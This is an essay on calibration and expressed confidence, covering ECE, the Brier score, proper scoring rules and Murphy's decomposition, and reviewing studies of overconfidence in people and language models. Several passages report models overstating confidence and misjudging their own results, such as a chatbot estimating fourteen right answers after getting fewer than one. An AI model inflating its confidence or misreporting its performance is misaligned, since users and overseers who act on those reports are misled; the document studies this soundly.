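# Expressed Confidence and Calibration in People and Language Models, and the Limits of Removing Uncertainty

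## What calibration measures and what it leaves out

Calibration is the match between a reasoner's confidence in claims and how often those claims turn out true. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gave the classic definition for forecasters: of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a 30% probability, about 30% happen in the long run. The same standard applies to answers about settled facts, so someone who is "80% sure" of each of a hundred answers should get about eighty right.

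Meteorologists worked out much of the mathematics of calibration, since they issue probabilities every day and soon learn the outcomes. Psychologists then used it to study human judgement, and more recently machine-learning researchers have applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text. Calibration matters in all these fields because people act on stated probabilities. For example, a doctor who is told that a diagnosis is 90% likely to be right may skip a further test that they would have ordered at 60%.

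### Chance, credence and expressed confidence

Suppose a teacher asks a student a history question. The student gets 60% of such questions right. The student privately thinks there is about a 75% chance of being right, but says "definitely" out loud.

These are three different quantities. The 60% is the chance that the answer is right. Any particular answer about the date of a battle is either right or wrong, so "chance" here means how often answers to similar questions are right. The 75% is the student's credence, the degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. "Definitely" is expressed confidence, the certainty that a speaker conveys in a number, a phrase or a tone of voice.

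The student has misjudged, with a credence of 75% when only 60% of the answers are right, and has also misreported, by expressing near 100% confidence. The two errors can cancel. If the student said "60%" every time while still having a credence of 75%, they would look perfectly calibrated. Calibration data usually consist of expressed confidences and outcomes, so we can't tell from a mismatch between them which error produced it. In lecture slides from 2004, the statistician Tilmann Gneiting makes the same distinction between "my best assessment" and "my actual forecast", and asks what would make a forecaster report the first.

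It is less clear that language models have a credence to misreport. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three ways researchers measure a model's confidence. They can ask the model for a percentage. They can ask it the same question many times, so that if it names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 runs, they infer a confidence of about 95%. Or they can ask whether it is true that Fincher directed the film and read off the probability that the model assigns to the word "True". The percentage is expressed confidence. The probability of "True" is an internal signal, meaning information inside the model, such as word probabilities or network activations, that predicts whether its answer is right.

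These numbers may not reveal a degree of belief. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive and add that the usual measurements might miss credences even if they exist. A model could produce well-calibrated percentages by imitating a well-calibrated person. Human beliefs are not so transparent either. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) retells an exchange in which an audience member objects to the word "beliefs" for language models, and the speaker answers that it is also unclear what people's beliefs are, or whether they are consistent. The measures below don't depend on settling this, because they need only a list of stated confidences and a list of outcomes. But belief does matter when someone wants to know whether a model that sounds too sure is mistaken or is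 misreporting what it believes.

### Three answerers

Suppose A, B and C each answer the same 100 questions and get 60 right. The questions are open-ended, so it can make sense to have low confidence in one's best answer. On a true-or-false question, anyone with 30% confidence in an answer should switch to the other one.

Respondent A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Respondent B assigns 90% confidence to 50 answers, 45 of which are right, and 30% to the other 50, 15 of which are right. Respondent C assigns 95% confidence to every answer.

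The standard way to plot such data is a reliability diagram, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of right answers on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. A has one point, at (0.60, 0.60), and B has two, at (0.90, 0.90) and (0.30, 0.30). C has one point, at (0.95, 0.60), which is far below the diagonal and indicates overconfidence.

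Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal. Group the answers by stated confidence. If $n_k$ of the $N$ answers carry confidence $P_k$, and a fraction $f_k$ of those are right, then

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert f_k-P_k\rvert .$$

A and B both have an ECE of 0. C's is 0.35.

Some language models have shown a milder form of C's pattern, often giving the same high confidence whether their answer is right or wrong. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right 85% of the time when it did. Newer models have since replaced both.

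A and B have the same ECE, but B is the more useful adviser because listeners can use B's stated confidence to decide which answers to act on and which to look up. A's listeners learn only how accurate A is on average, which doesn't help them judge a particular answer.

### The Brier score and why it rewards the true credence

A score that does separate A from B is the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probability $p_i$ and outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

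$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i-y_i)^2 .$$

Lower scores are better. Each of A's 60 right answers scores $(0.6-1)^2=0.16$ and each of the 40 wrong ones scores $0.6^2=0.36$, for an average of 0.24. B averages 0.09 on the confident half and 0.21 on the doubtful half, so 0.15 overall. C scores only 0.0025 on each right answer but 0.9025 on each wrong one, for an average of 0.3625. That is worse than the 0.25 C would have scored by attaching 50% to every answer.

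The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that existing grading schemes tempted forecasters to game them, because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather. He thought a good scheme should not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. He also warned that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". His original score adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score.

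The proof takes two lines. Let $q$ be the reasoner's credence and $p$ the number reported. By the reasoner's own lights, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = p^2-2pq+q$$
$$=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the square is zero only when $p=q$, so reporting a number above or below the true credence raises the expected penalty.

A scoring rule is proper if an honest report gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Replacing the squared difference with the absolute difference $\lvert p-y\rvert$ makes the rule improper. For someone whose credence is 0.6, an honest report then has an expected penalty of $0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6=0.48$, while a report of 100% has an expected penalty of only 0.40, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

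*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) lists the logarithmic score as another strictly proper rule, alongside the Brier score. It is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. This rule is much harsher at the extremes, and a wrong answer at 100% gets an infinite penalty, which Gemini 3.1 Pro would have received in the experiment above. Simple misclassification error, which checks only whether the stated probability fell on the correct side of one half, is proper but not strictly proper. Under it, a reasoner with a credence of 0.6 gets the same score for saying 99% as for saying 60%.

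Propriety removes the incentive to misreport a credence, but it does not correct a credence that is poorly judged. If C sincerely has a credence of 0.95 in every answer, C's best policy is to say so, and C will still score 0.3625. The proof also assumes that the reasoner cares only about the expected score. Researchers try to make this assumption true for language models when they build training rewards from the Brier score.

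### Taking the Brier score apart

The identity in the proof gives more than it was asked for. Put the observed frequency $f_k$ where the credence $q$ stood. Among the answers with stated confidence $P_k$, the average squared error is

$$(P_k-f_k)^2+f_k(1-f_k).$$

Now average over the groups, with weights $n_k/N$, and write $\bar y$ for the overall fraction of right answers. Since the weighted average of the $f_k$ is $\bar y$, the second piece becomes

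$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} f_k(1-f_k)=\bar y(1-\bar y)-\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-\bar y)^2 ,$$

and so

$$\text{BS}=\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{outcome variance}} .$$

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this decomposition in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). The first term, "reliability", is misleadingly named because it measures a lack of reliability, so 0 is perfect. Resolution measures how well differing confidence levels separate true claims from false ones. It has a minus sign because higher resolution is better.

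| Answerer | Reliability | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| B: 90% or 30% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C: always 95% | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.3625 | 0.35 |

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* replaces Murphy's lengthy derivation with another way to read the terms. Recalibrating an answerer means replacing each stated confidence with the frequency observed at that confidence. C's 95% becomes 60%, which turns C into A and lowers the score from 0.3625 to 0.24. The improvement, 0.1225, is the reliability term. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated answerer scores than someone who always states the overall frequency. For B, those scores are 0.15 and 0.24, so the resolution is 0.09. This method doesn't require squared errors, so it works for other scores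 too.

It also shows which fault is easy to repair. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert note that a statistical correction can always enforce reliability afterwards, but no such correction improves resolution. Relabelling can turn C into A but not into B, because C's 95% carries no information about which answers are the good ones. Brier's 1950 paper has a real example of the repairable fault. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained after only about half of those that gave a probability of 80% or more, but after fewer than a tenth of those below 20%. The forecasts separated wet days from dry ones but gave the wrong probabilities, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

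### Sharpness, subject to calibration

A achieved a perfect ECE without any insight into the questions beyond a rough sense of A's own success rate. Jochen Bröcker remarks in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that reliable forecasts are not difficult to produce if they don't have to be informative. Some randomised forecasting rules stay calibrated in the long run even when an adversary picks the outcomes.

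*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) demonstrates the problem with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer draws a number μ at random, then draws the outcome from a bell curve centred on μ with variance 1. μ represents the current state of the atmosphere. An ideal forecaster sees μ and forecasts exactly that bell curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the same wider curve, centred on 0 with variance 2, which correctly describes all the outcomes pooled together. A standard check is whether outcomes land in each tenth of their forecast distributions a tenth of the time. Both forecasters pass, as do two others whose individual forecasts are deliberately biased.

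Gneiting and colleagues conclude that a forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, which for yes-or-no claims means how close the stated probabilities are to 0 or 1. Unlike calibration, it depends only on the forecasts, so sharpness alone doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything. C, for example, is sharper than B but has no resolution. Among calibrated answerers facing the same questions, however, the sharper one does know more. A calibrated answerer has $f_k=P_k$, so its Brier score reduces to the average of $P_k(1-P_k)$, which shrinks as the stated probabilities move towards 0 or 1.

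### Outcome variance is not irreducible uncertainty

The last term in Murphy's decomposition, which the literature calls "uncertainty", is only the variance of the outcomes, coded as ones and zeros. Resolution can offset any amount of it, so it is not an irreducible part of the error. Readers could easily think otherwise, because Murphy's abstract describes it as a measure of the "uncertainty inherent in the events", and Dimitriadis and colleagues speak of the inherent difficulty of the prediction problem.

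In the running example, the "uncertainty" term is 0.24 for everyone, because everyone got 60 answers right. B's resolution offsets 0.09 of that. Somebody judging the same answers with an encyclopedia would assign 100% confidence to the 60 right ones and 0% to the 40 wrong ones. Their resolution would be 0.24 and their Brier score 0, but the "uncertainty" term would still be 0.24.

If a fair coin lands heads in fifty of a hundred tosses, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. So do the truth values of a hundred history statements of which exactly half are true. Looking up the statements in a library would remove all of the uncertainty about them, but library research would not help predict the coin tosses. Irreducible uncertainty is whatever would remain after some stated improvement, such as more data or more computation, so a statistic computed only from outcomes cannot measure it.

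*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits the expected loss into miscalibration, a loss from discarding information, and a remainder. In its example, an event has a 90% probability in half of all cases and 10% in the other half. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but ignoring which half a case belongs to adds 0.16 to their Brier score. Now suppose that 50 of the 100 questions A answers are about geography, where each answerer gets 45 right, and 50 are about chemistry, where each gets 15 right. A's 0.24 then consists of 0.09 for ignoring the subject and a remainder of 0.15. Someone who knows only the subject of each question can't reduce that remainder, but someone who also knew which chemistry questions were hard could. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado therefore call the last term irreducible only relative to the information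 used.

The decomposition works differently for question-answering than for weather. A forecaster doesn't affect whether it rains, but when the outcome is "my answer was right", the answerer's own skill determines the outcome variance. That variance is small both for someone who is nearly always right and for someone who is nearly always wrong, so a poorly calibrated answerer can still get a good Brier score. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across languages, reports that the language model LLaMA-3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, about 0.42, but also one of its best Brier scores outside English, about 0.20. In Chinese the model was mostly wrong and moderately unsure. A steady gap of 0.42 between confidence and accuracy adds about 0.18 (0.42 squared) to the Brier score, and outcomes that are nearly all alike add very little more. Brier scores support comparisons between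 answerers on the same questions, but even then it helps to check how many each got right.

### Calibration belongs to a set of claims

Calibration can't be judged from a single answer, because it depends on how often answers given with the same confidence are right. If B gives an answer with 90% confidence and it turns out wrong, that does not show that B is poorly calibrated, since a well-calibrated answerer would be wrong about one time in ten at that confidence. Likewise, one right answer from C does not show that C is well calibrated.

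The number of answers needed to detect miscalibration depends on the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Of 50 answers at 90%, a perfectly calibrated answerer would usually get between 41 and 49 right, so B's 45 is only weak evidence of good calibration. C's 60 out of 100 at 95% is strong evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated answerer would get about 95, give or take four or five. Both ranges assume independent answers. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews the conditions under which a coherent reasoner should expect to be calibrated. A reasoner who learns each outcome before making the next judgement should always expect it. Without that feedback, a reasoner who treats a set of events as interchangeable should expect it only if they also regard the events as independent. A hundred predictions that all depend on the same election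 can fail together without showing that any of the credences was unreasonable.

Someone also has to choose the set of propositions over which calibration is measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) defines a credence of 0.2 in a proposition as calibrated if one-fifth of the propositions *like it* are true, but notes that those who use the definition don't explain which propositions are alike. Its supplement, *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, quotes an example from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. If somebody is going to think the same way about all yellow toadstools, the best degree of belief that one is unwholesome is the proportion of them that are. But the proportion may be different for small yellow toadstools under oak trees, and a person who could tell them apart would do better to have two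 degrees of belief.

A is in the same position as Ramsey's toadstool-eater. A is calibrated over all 100 questions, but underconfident by 30 points on the geography questions and overconfident by 30 points on the chemistry questions. The claim that A is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the set of questions.

### How grouping changes the ECE

A, B and C each use only one or two numbers, so their answers can be grouped by exact value. Many systems produce a different probability for nearly every case. If every stated value is distinct, each group holds a single answer, each $f_k$ is 0 or 1, and the decomposition becomes trivial. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes, reliability then equals the entire Brier score and resolution equals the outcome variance, however good the forecasts are. To avoid this, analysts sort similar confidences into bins, often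 ten of equal width, and compare average confidence with average accuracy in each.

Binning can hide calibration errors. Suppose an answerer says 81% on half the questions and gets all of those right, then says 89% on the other half and gets 70% of those right. Confidence differs from accuracy by 19 points at both levels, but in a single bin from 80% to 90% both average 85%, so the binned ECE is 0. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes this as binning concealing opposite residuals. Small samples can instead inflate the estimate. *V-ECE* (2026) points out that the usual estimate comes out positive even for a perfectly calibrated model, because the observed frequencies are noisy. With only ten answers at 90%, a perfectly calibrated answerer would show an average gap of about 0.07.

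The choice of bins can change results in practice. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the diagrams differed drastically. Dai and Wang recomputed the ECE of GPT-5.2 on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using the same answers and stated confidences each time. The ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers: The Triptych* (2023) cites a review's warning that arbitrary bins let an analyst "fudge results", on purpose or by accident.

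Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a method in which the data, not the analyst, determine the bins. It sorts the answers by stated confidence and merges a group with the one below it whenever the more confident group has a lower frequency of right answers, repeating until the frequency never falls as confidence rises. The method assumes that higher confidence goes with a higher chance of being right. Some assumption is unavoidable, since *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no estimator can recover the squared version of ECE from finite data without one. An ECE of 0.08 therefore means little without the number of bins and the number of answers behind it. An ECE of 0.35 from a hundred answers that all carry the same confidence does not depend on the choice of bins, because there is only one way to group them.

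Even a trustworthy ECE can be deceptively low. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that this happens when confidence is uniformly high and accuracy happens to be high too. If C takes an easier test and gets 95 out of 100 answers right, C's ECE drops from 0.35 to 0, although C still states 95% confidence in every answer and is no better at recognizing which ones to doubt.

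C and B raise different questions. Relabelling C's stated confidence could easily correct its miscalibration, but people and language models keep making the same error. What causes it? B is calibrated but still scores 0.15. How much of a calibrated reasoner's remaining uncertainty could more evidence, more computation or a willingness to say "I don't know" remove?

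## How far people and language models are overconfident

Psychologists often find that people are overconfident when asked to state their confidence as a percentage, though less so than respondent C, who stated 95% confidence in every answer and got 60% right. Researchers find much the same in language models. The gap between confidence and accuracy depends heavily on how hard the questions are, and on easy questions confidence is often lower than accuracy.

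### Three forms of overconfidence

In 2008, Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguished three meanings of "overconfidence". Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student expects 80 out of 100 and gets 60. Overplacement is an exaggerated belief that you are better than other people, as when an average driver feels sure of being in the top tenth. Overprecision is excessive certainty that you know the truth, as when someone gives ranges for the lengths of rivers, claims 90% confidence in each, and captures the true length only half the time.

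A person can show one form of overconfidence without another. A student who is convinced they failed an exam they passed underestimates their score but is still overprecise, because they are too certain of their estimate. Most studies can't separate overestimation from overprecision because they ask for confidence that a particular answer is correct. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that being too certain of an answer is then the same as overestimating the chance of being right.

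Overestimation and overplacement tend to occur on different tasks. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but rank themselves too low against others, and on easy tasks they tend to do the reverse. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises Moore and Healy's explanation that people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's. Suppose a class expects to score about 70 on a test, but the test is hard and everybody gets 40. A student who noticed the difficulty might guess 50 for themselves and 60 for the others, overestimating their own score while wrongly placing themselves below average. On an easy test where everybody gets 95, an equally cautious student might guess 90 for themselves and 80 for the others, which is underestimation combined with overplacement.

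### People on two-choice and interval questions

The classic test offers two answers and asks for a confidence between 50% and 100%. Dorst (2021), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, gave 200 US residents 20 pairs of large American cities each and asked which city in each pair has more people. Average confidence was 79.8%, and 68.0% of the answers were right. Dorst then split the pairs by how many answers were right. On the hard pairs, average confidence was 75.1%, but accuracy was 45.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In some of these pairs, the more famous city is the smaller one, as with Seattle and San Jose. On the easy pairs, average confidence was 84.7% and accuracy was 92.1%.

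Accuracy differed by 47 points between the two groups of questions, but confidence differed by fewer than 10. This pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones is called the hard-easy effect. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in 1977.

People show more overconfidence on interval questions, which ask for a range that has a 90% chance of containing, say, the length of the Amazon. Calibrated ranges would miss the true value one time in ten, but people's ranges miss as often as half the time.

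Still, people aren't overconfident about everything. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), 502 Americans predicted football games during the 2023–24 season. They expected to get 58.7% right and got 60.6%.

### Language models and the hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues studied eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. Five are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The other six are chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. Across all the question sets, the models averaged 88% confidence in their favoured answers and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law-school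 admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

Logic puzzles differ from science trivia in more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model learns a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at which the person will die, and then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the right probability. For a person of the given sex, let $q_i$ be the chance of dying at age $i$ after reaching it, and $S_i$ the chance of reaching age $i$ from the stated starting age. A guess of $k$ with a margin of $r$ years is then right with probability

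$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i .$$

Every LifeEval answer therefore has a known chance of being right, and nobody has to count successes.

With a one-year margin, the models were overconfident: their average confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. With a twenty-year margin, they were underconfident, averaging 80.5% when the actual probability was 92.0%. People show the same pattern, known as the hard-easy effect. In this task, the difficulty is evident from the question.

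The average hides a large difference between chat models and reasoning models. Michael and colleagues calculated how fast overconfidence grows as the best achievable probability falls. A model that ignored difficulty would have a slope of about 1. Claude Haiku 3 came close to this, with a slope of 0.996 and an average stated confidence of about 80%. The chat models averaged 0.73 and the reasoning models 0.17. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The models may have seen the life tables in training, but the chat models had that advantage too and did not use it.

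*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested fifteen newer models, three times each, on 200 private four-choice questions written for the study. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models were GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, GPT-5 Mini and Nano, Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Flash-Lite.

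Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the best Brier score, 0.103. Five of the fifteen models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. The top scores reflect resolution (higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones) as well as accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the answers right, and would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% every time.

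Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so not all recent models are overconfident. But good calibration on one test doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gave many wrong answers at 100% confidence in Dai and Wang's experiment. Models reported 25% confidence on the "unknowable" questions but answered far more than a quarter of them correctly, which suggests that the answer options contained clues. The human baseline of 0.105 came from a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, so it can't show how people in general compare.

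Difficulty also affects overconfidence in other tests. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares stated confidence with accuracy for twelve models. On standard tasks, the gap ranged from 2.5 points of underconfidence to 41 points of overconfidence. On hard tasks, every model was overconfident, by 20 to 63 points.

### Whether models respond to difficulty as people do

Xu and colleagues compared the hard-easy effect in language models with the effect in Moore and Healy's human data. They gave three models from 2024, Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. The models' confidence followed difficulty less closely than people's did. Claude 3 Sonnet got 89.7% right in high-school biology, with a calibration error of 2.3 points. In expert physics it got 28.9% right, with an error of 55.6 points, because its confidence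 had barely changed.

The comparison is limited because the people and the models answered different questions. People's confidence can be just as insensitive to difficulty when nothing in a question indicates that it is hard, as Dorst's city pairs show. The insensitivity that Xu and colleagues found also does not extend to all language models, since the reasoning models' confidence tracked difficulty closely on LifeEval.

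The models' stated confidence also changed when they were told to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and then as people of various races, genders and ages, but their accuracy stayed about the same. They expressed more confidence as experts than as laymen, more as an Asian persona than as personas of other races, and less as a female persona than as personas of other genders. Their stated confidence therefore can't depend only on how likely the answer is to be right.

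GPT-4o was better calibrated when asked about its confidence separately from the answer. Its calibration error was 30.6 points when it answered ten expert chemistry questions and estimated its score in the same prompt, but 16.1 points when it only estimated how many it could get right.

### Estimating a score before and after the task

People can judge how they did on a test better after taking it than before. Cash and colleagues tested whether the same is true of chatbots. In five studies between November 2023 and March 2025, they gave the same tasks to people and to chatbots that were free to use at the time. In the first two studies, people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard (later Gemini 1.0 Ultra) predicted football games and Oscar winners. In the other three, people and chatbots estimated their scores before and after the main round, and nobody told them which answers were right.

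| Task | Answerer | Right | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
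| 30 questions about a university | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

In a sketching game, Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly identified fewer than one sketch in twenty, but afterwards estimated its score at fourteen. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel), a news story from the researchers' university, Carnegie Mellon, concluded that only people could adjust their expectations. The sketching results fit that conclusion, since people's average error about their own score fell from 2.95 sketches to 2.36 after playing, while ChatGPT's rose from 1.47 to 3.67. The trivia results don't, because both Claude models' estimates improved while people's became so pessimistic that they were below chance. On the university questions, Haiku's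 estimates improved a little, people's improved by an amount that could be luck, and the other chatbots' got worse.

Cash and colleagues also measured resolution, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. On the trivia questions people scored 0.50 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 0.65, but on the sketches people scored 0.79 and ChatGPT-4 scored 0.76, so neither group has a general advantage. Each chatbot average comes from up to 100 runs of one model, which is more like one person taking a quiz 100 times than like 100 people taking it. The averages are therefore precise for those particular models but provide little evidence about chatbots as a class.

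Moore has run a study that, unlike these, measures all three forms of overconfidence in both people and current models. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, both groups guessed how other people had answered survey questions, as in the game show *Family Feud*, then estimated their own and others' performance. The platform, which collects forecasts of a study's findings before their release, listed no results in late October and gave 30 November 2026 as the deadline for forecasts.

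### Debates in which both sides expect to win

A debate has one winner, so the two debaters' chances of winning must average 50%. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, used this to test for overplacement without needing to know who won. In the first half of 2025 they staged 60 three-round policy debates among ten models, including o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model and Qwen-Max. After writing each speech, a model privately stated its chance of winning.

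The debaters' average confidence that they would win was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. It rose even though hearing the other side's case should have made some debaters more confident and others less. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher. Prasad and Nguyen call this logically impossible, which is too strong. Only one side can win, but each may have reasonable grounds for expecting to, since neither saw the other's latest speech before stating its confidence. The average is better evidence of overconfidence, because private information can't justify an average above 50%.

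Human college debaters in an earlier study averaged 65%, with individual answers varying far more than the models' did.

### Chatbots in ordinary use

People rarely ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage. They get a fluent answer, which expresses confidence through its tone and any caveats. In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact examined such answers in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the replies on factuality, transparency about uncertainty and sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

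Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods on sensitive civic topics. Chatbots often failed by leaving out a caveat, such as when they presented outdated figures as current or described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and identified 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models it tested identified an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window as real. Both projects show that users often get no warning on the answers that need one, but neither compares confidence with accuracy over a set of answers, so they can't show how overconfident chatbots are in everyday use.

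### Whether miscalibration shows irrationality

The studies measure how confident people are and how often they are right. Dorst argues that they don't measure how much confidence people's evidence justifies, so they don't show that someone who is right on only 60% of their "80% sure" answers is unreasonable.

Even a perfect reasoner can be miscalibrated. Suppose someone draws a coin from an urn of 60 two-headed and 40 two-tailed coins and is about to toss it 100 times. The rational credence in heads is 60% for each toss, but either every toss will land heads or none will, so a rational forecaster is certain to be badly miscalibrated. Misleading evidence can also make a good reasoner miscalibrated. A pupil whose teacher handed out an outdated textbook will be confidently wrong about a lot of geography without having reasoned badly.

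Dorst argues that the hard-easy effect can arise in a rational person. Suppose a forecaster knows the exact bias of every coin in a large collection, always bets on the likelier side, and states the bias as her confidence. Over all tosses she is calibrated. Some of the batches in which unusually few of her bets succeeded contained many weakly biased coins, and her confidence was lower there, but others were just unlucky, which she couldn't have allowed for. In Dorst's simulations, such a forecaster averaged 72.7% confidence on batches where 60% of the bets succeeded, and only 77% on batches where 90% did. She looks overconfident on "hard" batches and underconfident on "easy" ones because the batches are sorted by their results, which depend partly on luck.

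The same calibration score can be evidence for or against overconfidence, depending on the test-taker's overall accuracy. In Dorst's worked example, a test-taker named Calvin gives 50 answers with 80% confidence and gets 70% of them right. An observer who knows only this should raise their credence that Calvin is substantially overconfident from 37.5% to 78%. But if the observer also knows that Calvin got just half of the whole test right, and therefore expects his answers to do ten points worse than his evidence warranted, the same 70% should lower that credence to 22%, because a rational Calvin would probably have scored the same under those conditions.

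A similar argument applies to ranges. A 90% range for the length of the Amazon amounts to two claims, each held with 95% confidence, that the river is at least as long as the lower bound and at most as long as the upper bound. The two claims can't both be false, so the range's miss rate is the sum of their failure rates. If only 75% of such claims are true on a hard test, the ranges will miss 25% + 25% = 50% of the time, which is about what experiments find.

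I think Dorst is right about the inference and has not shown that people's actual results are rational.

In the city study, people got 45.2% of the hard pairs right. Out of 8 million simulated tests, only 183 had a success rate of 51.5% or lower, so bad luck alone doesn't plausibly explain the result. To match the human curves, Dorst had to add random errors with a standard deviation of 30 points to the rational confidence, which Dorst concedes is "worryingly-high". A model in which some people's evidence about cities is misleading overall matched the curves with smaller random errors, but Dorst thought of applying it only after seeing the data.

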